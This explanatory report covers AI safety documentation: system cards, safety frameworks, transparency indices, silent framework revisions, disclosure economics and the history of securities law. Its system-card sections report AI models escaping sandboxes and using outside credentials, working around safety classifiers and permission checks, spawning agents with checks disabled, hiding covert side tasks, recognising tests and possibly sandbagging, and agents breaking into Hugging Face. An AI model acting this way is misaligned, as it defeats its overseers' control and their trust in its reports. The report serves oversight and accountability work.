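# Making AI Safety Documentation Standard and Mandatory

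## What is AI safety documentation?

AI safety documentation is a developer's written record of an AI model's risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. Some of it is public and some goes only to a regulator. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, began publishing such documents voluntarily. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They noted that most of this work was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The main ones are California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

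### The documents

The best known document is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Its name varies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for how to report dangerous-capability tests, uses "model report" and lists "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as other names for the same thing. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction from "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

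Four other documents surround it.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it appears | What decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, with results from outside testers | Customers, researchers, journalists, regulators | With the model, with corrections afterwards | Whether to release the model, and behind which safeguards |
| Safety framework | The developer | Staff who approve releases, regulators, the public | Before the models it covers, with periodic revisions | Which capability calls for which safeguard |
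| Incident report | The developer, sometimes an outside investigator | Regulators, the organisations harmed, other developers | After something goes wrong | What to repair, restrict or pause |
| Training-data summary | The developer | Copyright holders, researchers, regulators | With the model | Whether to license, object or sue |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The developer | Officials | On a schedule or around a release | Whether to ask for more, or to step in |

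In practice, the documents depend on one another. The framework sets thresholds, and the system card reports where a new model stands against them. An incident can change both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later published a technical report on the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released that September, describes the stricter controls on training and testing that the company introduced as a result.

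Some reports are confidential partly because a detailed account of a weapons-related test can help people who would misuse it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public version, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Anthropic's recent system cards link to a redacted copy of the August 2026 risk report.

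This kind of documentation predates the current concern about catastrophic risk. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, its training and test data, and its accuracy for different groups of people. Gebru and colleagues also proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components, to record why and how someone collected a dataset and what it is suitable for. Both proposals grew out of concern about bias and about people using models in ways their makers never intended. McCaslin and colleagues call model cards the most widely adopted effort of this kind. System cards are based on the same idea but are longer.

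### Evaluation, harness, elicitation

Most of a system card reports evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, for example, a model looks for 1,829 publicly known software flaws, and its score is the share it finds. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%.

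A language model by itself only produces text. To look for flaws in code, it needs software that shows it the code, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. This software is called the harness. Elicitation is everything the testers do to get the model's best performance, including the wording of the instructions, extra training, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. It also includes switching off the safeguards, since a model that refuses to look for flaws will score badly however skilled it is. A low score may therefore come from a weak model, a poorly built harness or a refusal, and McCaslin and colleagues complain that readers of published reports often can't tell which.

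Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of all the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This drop is better read as a change in tendency than as a loss of skill.

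### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic has since released successors to both, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the September card is still a fair example of AI safety documentation. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which blocks fewer.

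The opening pages describe the training data in a single long paragraph (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and give a knowledge cut-off of June 2026. They also explain which version of the model Anthropic tested. This matters because the company tests both the finished product and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and the two can behave very differently.

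#### Capability tests

About 30 pages then cover whether the model has reached the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of these thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic ran automated tests, including one on designing RNA sequences, and exercises with people. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 has passed CB-1 but not CB-2, though it says it is somewhat uncertain.

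When a threshold is written in words, the developer has to decide whether a model's scores meet it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successor's card, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher score would have met the threshold. The same complaint applies to the September card.

The framework also covers AI research and development, out of concern that a model could speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic rated this risk low because it judged the model to be well below the level of its human researchers and engineers. A separate chapter covers cybersecurity, with four main capability tests. Anthropic found that the model had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released.

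#### Safeguard tests

When a model has a dangerous capability, the next step is to establish whether its protections hold. Fable 5.1 relies on classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way of talking the model past its protections that would allow the worst uses. It also acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless work, because it chose a wide safety margin. Results without the classifiers were mixed. The model gave undesirable answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the model reads.

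Developers have considerable room to interpret their own test results. For example, when Anthropic had the helpful-only version plan and run simulated influence campaigns, the model scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be distinguished. Both reasons are sensible, but they are also reasons to build a better test, and readers of the card can't know what a better test would have found.

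#### Alignment findings

The longest part, at 49 pages, covers alignment, which is whether the model does what its developer and users intend without being forced to. An automated audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It was also among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

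Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain because of recent disclosures of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of the tests.

Models that can recognise a test also pose a difficulty for this whole part of the card. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's 5.2 models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and the company admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

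#### Outside testing

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers worked on particular questions, and the card includes their results in the relevant chapters. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found results consistent with Anthropic's low rating for AI research. Another partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and says it reported it for transparency.

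Outside evaluations are most useful when they disagree with the developer's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, contains an example. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's tests showed little progress in biology since the previous model, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. That is a guess, but without the outside results he would have had much less evidence to weigh against OpenAI's.

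#### The release decision

Anthropic states its release decision in the September card's summary and in pieces elsewhere, not in a chapter of its own. It gave Fable 5.1 a general release with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and it restricted access to Mythos 5.1. The capability findings explain the split, because under its framework Anthropic is cautious with a model that is past CB-1 and has record cyber skills. The card also has 27 pages on the model's own welfare and 40 on general performance in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work, which have little bearing on the decision.

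System cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test, and added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who quotes a score from a system card should say which version it came from.

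### Three kinds of standard

People who call for "standards" in AI safety may mean different kinds of rules, which food regulation can illustrate. A reporting standard requires disclosure, such as the European Union's rule that a packet of crisps must state how much salt it contains. That figure is useful only if every laboratory uses an agreed method, which a measurement standard sets. For salt, the method is to measure the sodium and multiply by 2.5. (American labels give the sodium, so a shopper who compares the two numbers directly will be misled.) A performance standard limits the salt itself, for example by setting a maximum amount for a loaf of bread.

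A reporting standard for AI evaluations would require developers to state details such as the number of test questions, the exact model version and the elicitation method. McCaslin and colleagues propose one, which they say is for judging how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could therefore meet the standard in full with a clear description of a poor test.

A measurement standard would have to fix the questions, the harness and the computing budget so that one company's 89.6% could be compared with another's. Scores are hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with those from its newest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. The nearest thing to a performance standard is a threshold like CB-2, which Anthropic wrote and applies to its own models.

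Documentation is standardised if it follows a common form and mandatory if the law requires it, and it can be either, both or neither. The early system cards were neither, since each company decided whether to publish one and what to include. Medical researchers report clinical trials against a shared checklist called CONSORT because journals ask them to, so the practice is standardised but legally voluntary. Transparency reports under California's SB 53 are mandatory but not standardised, since a frontier developer must publish one with a new frontier model but chooses the tests and the layout. The salt label is both standardised and mandatory, as is the EU's training-data summary, which must follow a European Commission template.

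A single document can also combine material tied to legal requirements with voluntary material. Anthropic tests its models under a framework it wrote to comply with California's act and the EU's code of practice, and it reports results in its system cards, but no law requires the 27 pages on the model's welfare.

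## How much do developers disclose when disclosure is voluntary?

When the choice is theirs, developers publish a good deal about what their models can do and much less about how they built them, what risks they found and how well the safeguards work. The amount also varies enormously between companies. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured it with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.)

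### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company makes public. One is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run used, and another is whether it has published a policy to protect whistleblowers. A company gets a point for each satisfactory disclosure. The score measures how open a company is, so a company with a high score may still have a dangerous model.

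*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025 (given as 40 in the summary).

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies sent in reports, often with new information | 58 | 85 |
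| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies sent in reports and researchers compiled the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

These averages aren't strictly comparable. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but it let companies add information they had never published, and on average each company did so for about 17 indicators. That accounts for much of the rise. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions, keeping only nine indicators the same, adapting 36 and adding 55 new ones. Some indicators also became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

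The mix of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added four companies, all of which scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. So the drop from 58 reflects harder questions and low-scoring newcomers as well as any real change in behaviour.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of companies that agreed to send in a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said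 it does not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

There is no later score to show whether the laws that took effect in 2026 have changed anything. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the Index as in its third edition.

Scores varied widely between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM earned every point on the 34 indicators about data, computing and other inputs, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, because market conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that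 these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little reward for a high one.

A company's score also depends on how much it cooperates with the researchers. After the first round of scoring, the researchers let companies clarify or correct their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Anthropic and Mistral did not submit their own reports in 2025, so they may have scored lower than if they had cooperated more.

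The total score is a rough guide to safety documentation because many indicators cover other matters, such as water use and organisation charts. Ten indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures against them. The table shows the share of points that seven of the companies earned on these ten, according to Wan and colleagues.

| Company | Risks (5 indicators) | Measures against them (5 indicators) |
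|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% |
| Amazon | 40% | 60% |
| Google | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points for data and other inputs, so its total score does not reflect its relatively good record on risks. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work.

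### The White House commitments

The Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), and reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

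*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

All 16 companies publicly reported their models' capabilities, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Capability results help sell a model, so companies would probably publish them without any commitment. The companies had promised to publish safety evaluations, so a lack of published evidence comes close to a broken promise.

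For most of the other commitments, a zero is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because the companies promised to act but not to prove to the public that they had. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company can have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. The average score for this commitment is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and they list Palantir among the companies with no points although it has full marks in their table.

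The average of 53% probably overstates how well the companies did. They scored 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, largely because companies that make no image or audio models received the points automatically. All 16 also earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to vague wording. The commitments include "protecting children", with no indication of what would count as doing so. Two people scored each company independently, and they agreed on only 76% of the scores before discussion. A company has little to fear from breaking a promise if careful readers can't agree on whether it was kept.

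In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say that some of them did so because they were asked to for the Index.

### Late and missing system cards

Even a company that publishes safety documentation can publish it too late to be useful. The best documented case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google announced on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" release, without a system card. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) described it as the company's most intelligent model and reported that it had gone straight to first place on LMArena, a site where people vote on which model gives the better answer. The Transformer newsletter article *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published system cards with their models. Two weeks after the release, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key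 safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international AI summits.

Google said the model was still experimental. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, which relays an interview with TechCrunch, Google's Tulsee Doshi said the company had already run safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. This explanation is less convincing because Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either. Google's most recent card was more than a year old. A spokesperson said safety was a "top priority" and more documents would follow.

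The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, while Google still labelled the model a "preview". An AI governance expert told Kahn and Nolan (2025) that it was "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish a detailed technical report only after the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and would report on dangerous capabilities separately at regular intervals. Gülen (2025) adds in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google keeps some of its safety findings for a separate audit.

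This looks more like a policy than an oversight. Google had decided to publish full documentation only for the finished product, which has some merit because an experimental model may change every few weeks. But the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, and the experimental label would not have deterred someone who wanted its help with something dangerous. This policy also lets a company postpone its own deadline, because the company decides when the experiment is over. Stanford HAI reports that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

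### Quiet changes to safety frameworks

Developers can also publish a safety framework and later weaken it. Readers usually learn about the changes from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those accounts leave out.

Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks that could still be found, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. The comparison covers 710 commitments, which are statements that the developer will, should or may do something. Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. New commitments counted as additions. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer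 will disclose or what happens as a result.

The last step was to ask what someone who read only the developer's account would know about each material change. If the account gave the change and its direction, Zhu classed it as announced. If it mentioned the subject but left out the direction or the substance, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. With M for the number of material changes, P for those partially announced and S for those that were silent, the two versions of the "silent revision rate" are:

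- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

When OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework, it made 42 material changes. It fully announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict omission rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is therefore 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 24% (10 of 42).

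Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account of the changes. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as undisclosed, is therefore 64%, and the lenient rate is 30%. The gap matters because partial announcements are common. A developer might note in a changelog that safeguard requirements have become less prescriptive, leaving readers to compare two long documents to find out which ones.

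The changes developers left out could be important. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its framework, it explained at length why it was loosening some of its commitments, but didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", but the definition of one threshold became less specific. The old version defined it as AI development accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, while the new version refers only to "historical rates".

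Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Under the strict rule, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added, and does not accuse anyone of hiding things.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in a single revision. If these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it both weakened and strengthened a commitment, but excluding those cases only lowers the 75% to 70%. A weaker commitment can also be a better one, for example if the old test had stopped being informative.

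The 64% covers only revisions that a company explained in prose or in a list. It excludes four xAI revisions published without any explanation and five Anthropic revisions published with a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit and so leaves none undisclosed. The result also depends on the unit counted. When Zhu counted sections of the document instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

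#### How reliable is the coding?

Zhu had Anthropic's Claude classify all 710 commitments using a written codebook, then personally reviewed 244 of the results and spot-checked the rest. Three more runs of the model gave different results for 249 commitments, which Zhu examined again. No other person coded any of the material, but two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 as a second check.

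All the coders agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a developer had announced a change. On that question, the second coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient rate. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore safer to quote, and the strict rate of 64% is better read as "somewhere over half". On the sample, the second coders' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

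A coder from outside the Claude family would also help, because models from one company may share blind spots and Anthropic's own framework is part of the study. Zhu has published the data, so anyone who doubts a classification can check it.

Some independent evidence supports this direction of change. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The review gave no company more than a C+. Zhu, however, found that Meta's changes to existing commitments strengthened them slightly more often than they weakened them.

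### Why don't developers disclose more?

A well-known argument in economics, called the unravelling argument, holds that voluntary disclosure should be almost complete. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality, buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, and this gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too, and so on down. Sanford Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

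Suppose every developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and models are spread evenly along the scale. A developer can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers value a model at its proven score. If the developer says nothing, they value the model at the average score of all silent developers.

If no developer publishes its score, customers value every model at 50. A developer with a score of 80 is then undervalued, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50. The remaining developers have scores from 0 to 50, so customers value their models at 25. Those above 25 then publish too, which lowers the value of the remaining models to 12.5, and so on. At each step, the highest-scoring developer that hasn't published would do better to publish, because customers value its model at only half its score. In the end, only a developer with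 a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

The evidence above suggests that AI doesn't work like this. If it did, no law would be needed, and customers could assume that any developer without a system card was hiding bad results. Economists have identified several assumptions that may not hold.

#### Disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed what happens when it costs something to publish. Suppose the cost is 20 points. A developer now publishes only if its score minus 20 is higher than the value of silence. Let c be the score at which a developer is indifferent. Everyone below c is silent, so customers value silence at c/2, and c must satisfy:

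c − 20 = c/2, which gives c = 40.

Every developer with a score below 40 therefore stays silent, and customers value them all at 20. A developer with a score of 30 would be left with 10 after the cost of publishing, which is less than the 20 it gets by staying silent. A developer with a score of 50 would be left with 30, so it publishes. In general the cut-off is twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

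The developers that disclose nothing now include mediocre ones as well as terrible ones, so a customer can't tell from that whether a developer would score 35 or 5.

For AI developers, the expense of preparing a document is minor compared with the harm rivals and lawyers might do with it. Frontier developers compete largely on computing power and data, and Wan and colleagues think companies may keep quiet about computing power as a deliberate strategy. Copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, and a detailed list of sources would help the plaintiffs. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. These risks fit the Index's finding that companies disclose least about data and computing power.

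Wan and colleagues note that being candid about risks could also increase a company's liability and invite lawsuits from people whom those risks later harm. A published test result would show that the developer knew about the danger. Verrecchia's cost is the same for every developer, but the legal cost rises as the results get worse, so the most important findings are also the most expensive to publish. If rivalry and legal risk together brought the cost to 35 points, the cut-off would rise to 70.

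But cost can't be the whole explanation, because IBM disclosed all the information the Index covers about its data and computing. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies are consistently more open. Business customers may insist on knowing more. IBM may also have less to protect from rivals, because it says its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, far less than the largest developers spend.

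#### Nobody knows whether the evidence exists

In the simple argument, customers know that a silent developer has a score to hide. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered the case where a silent developer may have no score. Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers have never tested their models and can't prove this, and that disclosure is again free. Those 50 are silent because they have nothing to publish, and the average quality of their models is 50. A developer with a bad result can also stay silent, and customers can't distinguish it from the developers that never tested.

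The cut-off is again the score at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, here about 41. About 21 of the 50 developers that tested have scores below this and stay silent. Their average score is roughly 21, but customers group them with the 50 untested developers, which brings the average for the whole silent group to 41. A developer with a score of 30 is therefore better off staying silent.

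This assumption fails in some cases for AI and holds in others. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed how far its test questions overlap with its training data, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies measured the overlap and disliked the result or never measured it. During the three weeks when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, outsiders had only Google's word that it had tested the model. If a developer's safety framework promises a particular test before release, a missing result suggests that the developer either broke the promise or got a bad result. This is one reason it matters when developers quietly remove such promises.

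#### Readers don't assume the worst

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high one. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it, and the guesser should treat silence as a 1.

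In practice, players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Guessers did not suspect strongly enough that a withheld number was low, as the players who withheld them had correctly expected. Guessers became more sceptical if they repeatedly learned what the withheld numbers were.

In the earlier example, suppose that half the customers reason correctly and half assume that every silent developer has the average score of 50. If developers scoring below c stay silent, customers who reason correctly estimate their score at c/2, so the average estimate across all customers is the mean of 50 and c/2. This equals c when c is about 33, so a third of developers stay silent even though disclosure is free.

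Readers of AI safety documentation are probably less suspicious than the players in the experiment, who knew that there was a number and that the other player had withheld it. Someone reading a changelog can't tell when it leaves out a change. Readers also don't often get the feedback that helped the guessers improve, because they rarely learn the result of a test that a developer chose not to publish.

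#### Claims are hard to check

The most important assumption for AI is that developers can't lie. Without it, a developer with a score of 20 can claim 90 as easily as one that scored 90. Customers would learn to ignore all claims and value every model at 50. Honest developers would then gain nothing from publishing even good results.

Customers can check many claims about capabilities themselves. If a company says its model is good at programming, they can give it a program to write. Safety claims are harder to check. To repeat a test on biological weapons, a member of the public would need details that developers withhold and, often, a helpful-only model. In the 2025 Index, only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and instructions needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

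Lies are probably rare, because a false statement can lead to lawsuits. But a developer can mislead people without lying, by choosing an easy test or making too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities. A law that forces every developer to publish would eliminate the group that stays silent in Verrecchia's model, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of misleading disclosure. It would also need to give outsiders some way to check the results.

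#### The people at risk are not the customers

All these versions of the argument assume that the readers of a disclosure can reward or punish the developer. A company that buys an AI model to write software cares mainly about how well the model does that. Most of the people who would suffer if a model helped someone make a biological weapon are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by switching to a competitor. A disclosure might therefore have little effect on sales, whether it reports a serious risk or reassures readers, even if they fully believe it. The developer would then have little commercial reason to pay for the tests, let alone publish the results.

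## How did disasters make reporting compulsory in finance and chemicals?

The US Congress made companies report to investors from 1933 and to people living near chemical plants from 1986, each time after a disaster. Investors can refuse to buy a company's shares, but people who live near a chemical plant are rarely its customers, and the same is true of most people at risk from an AI model.

### What companies disclosed before 1933

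Compulsory disclosure in American finance began before the federal laws of 1933 and 1934. The New York Stock Exchange first called for financial information from listed companies in 1869, although large industrial companies could largely avoid providing it by trading in the exchange's "unlisted" department, which closed in 1910. *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke, 1984) describes how the exchange then negotiated disclosure agreements company by company. By the early 1930s, an application to list shares had to cover 22 items, including the company's history, its assets and its arrangements for selling the shares.

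By 1933 every state except Nevada also had some kind of securities law. Kansas had passed an influential "blue sky law" in 1911, supposedly named after promoters who would sell shares in the blue sky itself. Kansas and seven states that copied its law required sellers to reveal any inside information that might affect the value of an issue. Railroads reported to a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, on a form that in 1920 covered 591 areas of their operations and finances.

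Hilke compared the 1933 Act item by item with the state laws in force in 1920. Almost every item in the Act already appeared in the public filings of several states, and a company could avoid those filings only by not selling its shares in those states.

Companies could still avoid the rules by moving their legal home to a more lenient state, and states competed to attract them, as Binz and Graham (2022) point out in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*. The exchange's rules also had gaps. Hilke dates its demand for outside audits to 1928, but Binz and Graham say that a requirement for audited statements took effect only in July 1933 and covered only newly listed companies, because older ones kept their original agreements. Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, a speech he gave as a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), noted that 38% of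 the companies on the exchange did not disclose their sales before the 1934 Act.

### The crash and the Pecora hearings

Share prices collapsed in the autumn of 1929, and by July 1932 the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost 89% of its value. A House committee later estimated that half of the $50 billion in securities sold in the United States in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless.

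Even so, more than three years passed between the crash and the first disclosure law. The Senate authorised an inquiry in March 1932, but its scope was narrow at first. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, President Herbert Hoover wanted it because he had heard that speculators were planning to drive share prices down for profit. The first witness, New York Stock Exchange president Richard Whitney, told the senators that the exchange was "a perfect institution".

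The inquiry made little headway until January 1933, when the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its counsel. Pecora questioned bankers about their own records. The securities arm of National City Bank had sold the public Peruvian government bonds despite internal reports that Peru was a bad risk. The bank's chairman, Charles Mitchell, had paid no income tax for 1929, and J. P. Morgan Jr., who testified in May, had paid none for 1931 or 1932. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) treats the inquiry as a prime example of how much congressional staff can matter.

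The government history page *The Stock Market Crash* notes that many of the practices Pecora exposed were legal. This made the hearings more useful to reformers, who could argue that prosecutors had no law to enforce. Disclosure is an obvious remedy when a bank sells bonds without revealing its own doubts about them, whereas a fall in share prices suggests no particular remedy. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)* dates the committee's report to June 16, 1934, ten days after Franklin Roosevelt signed the second of the two Acts, so the testimony influenced Congress long before the report appeared.

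### What the two Acts required

The Securities Act of May 1933 requires a company to register new securities before selling them, with a statement about its business, finances, managers and major shareholders. Investors can sue if the statement is false or leaves out something important. Officials do not judge whether the investment is good. Sommer explains that Congress could have given them that power, as the state laws did, but chose a disclosure system like England's.

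The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 added a duty to keep reporting. Companies listed on national exchanges had to file audited balance sheets and income statements, and the new SEC enforced both laws. Companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of an exchange, mostly escaped this duty for another 30 years.

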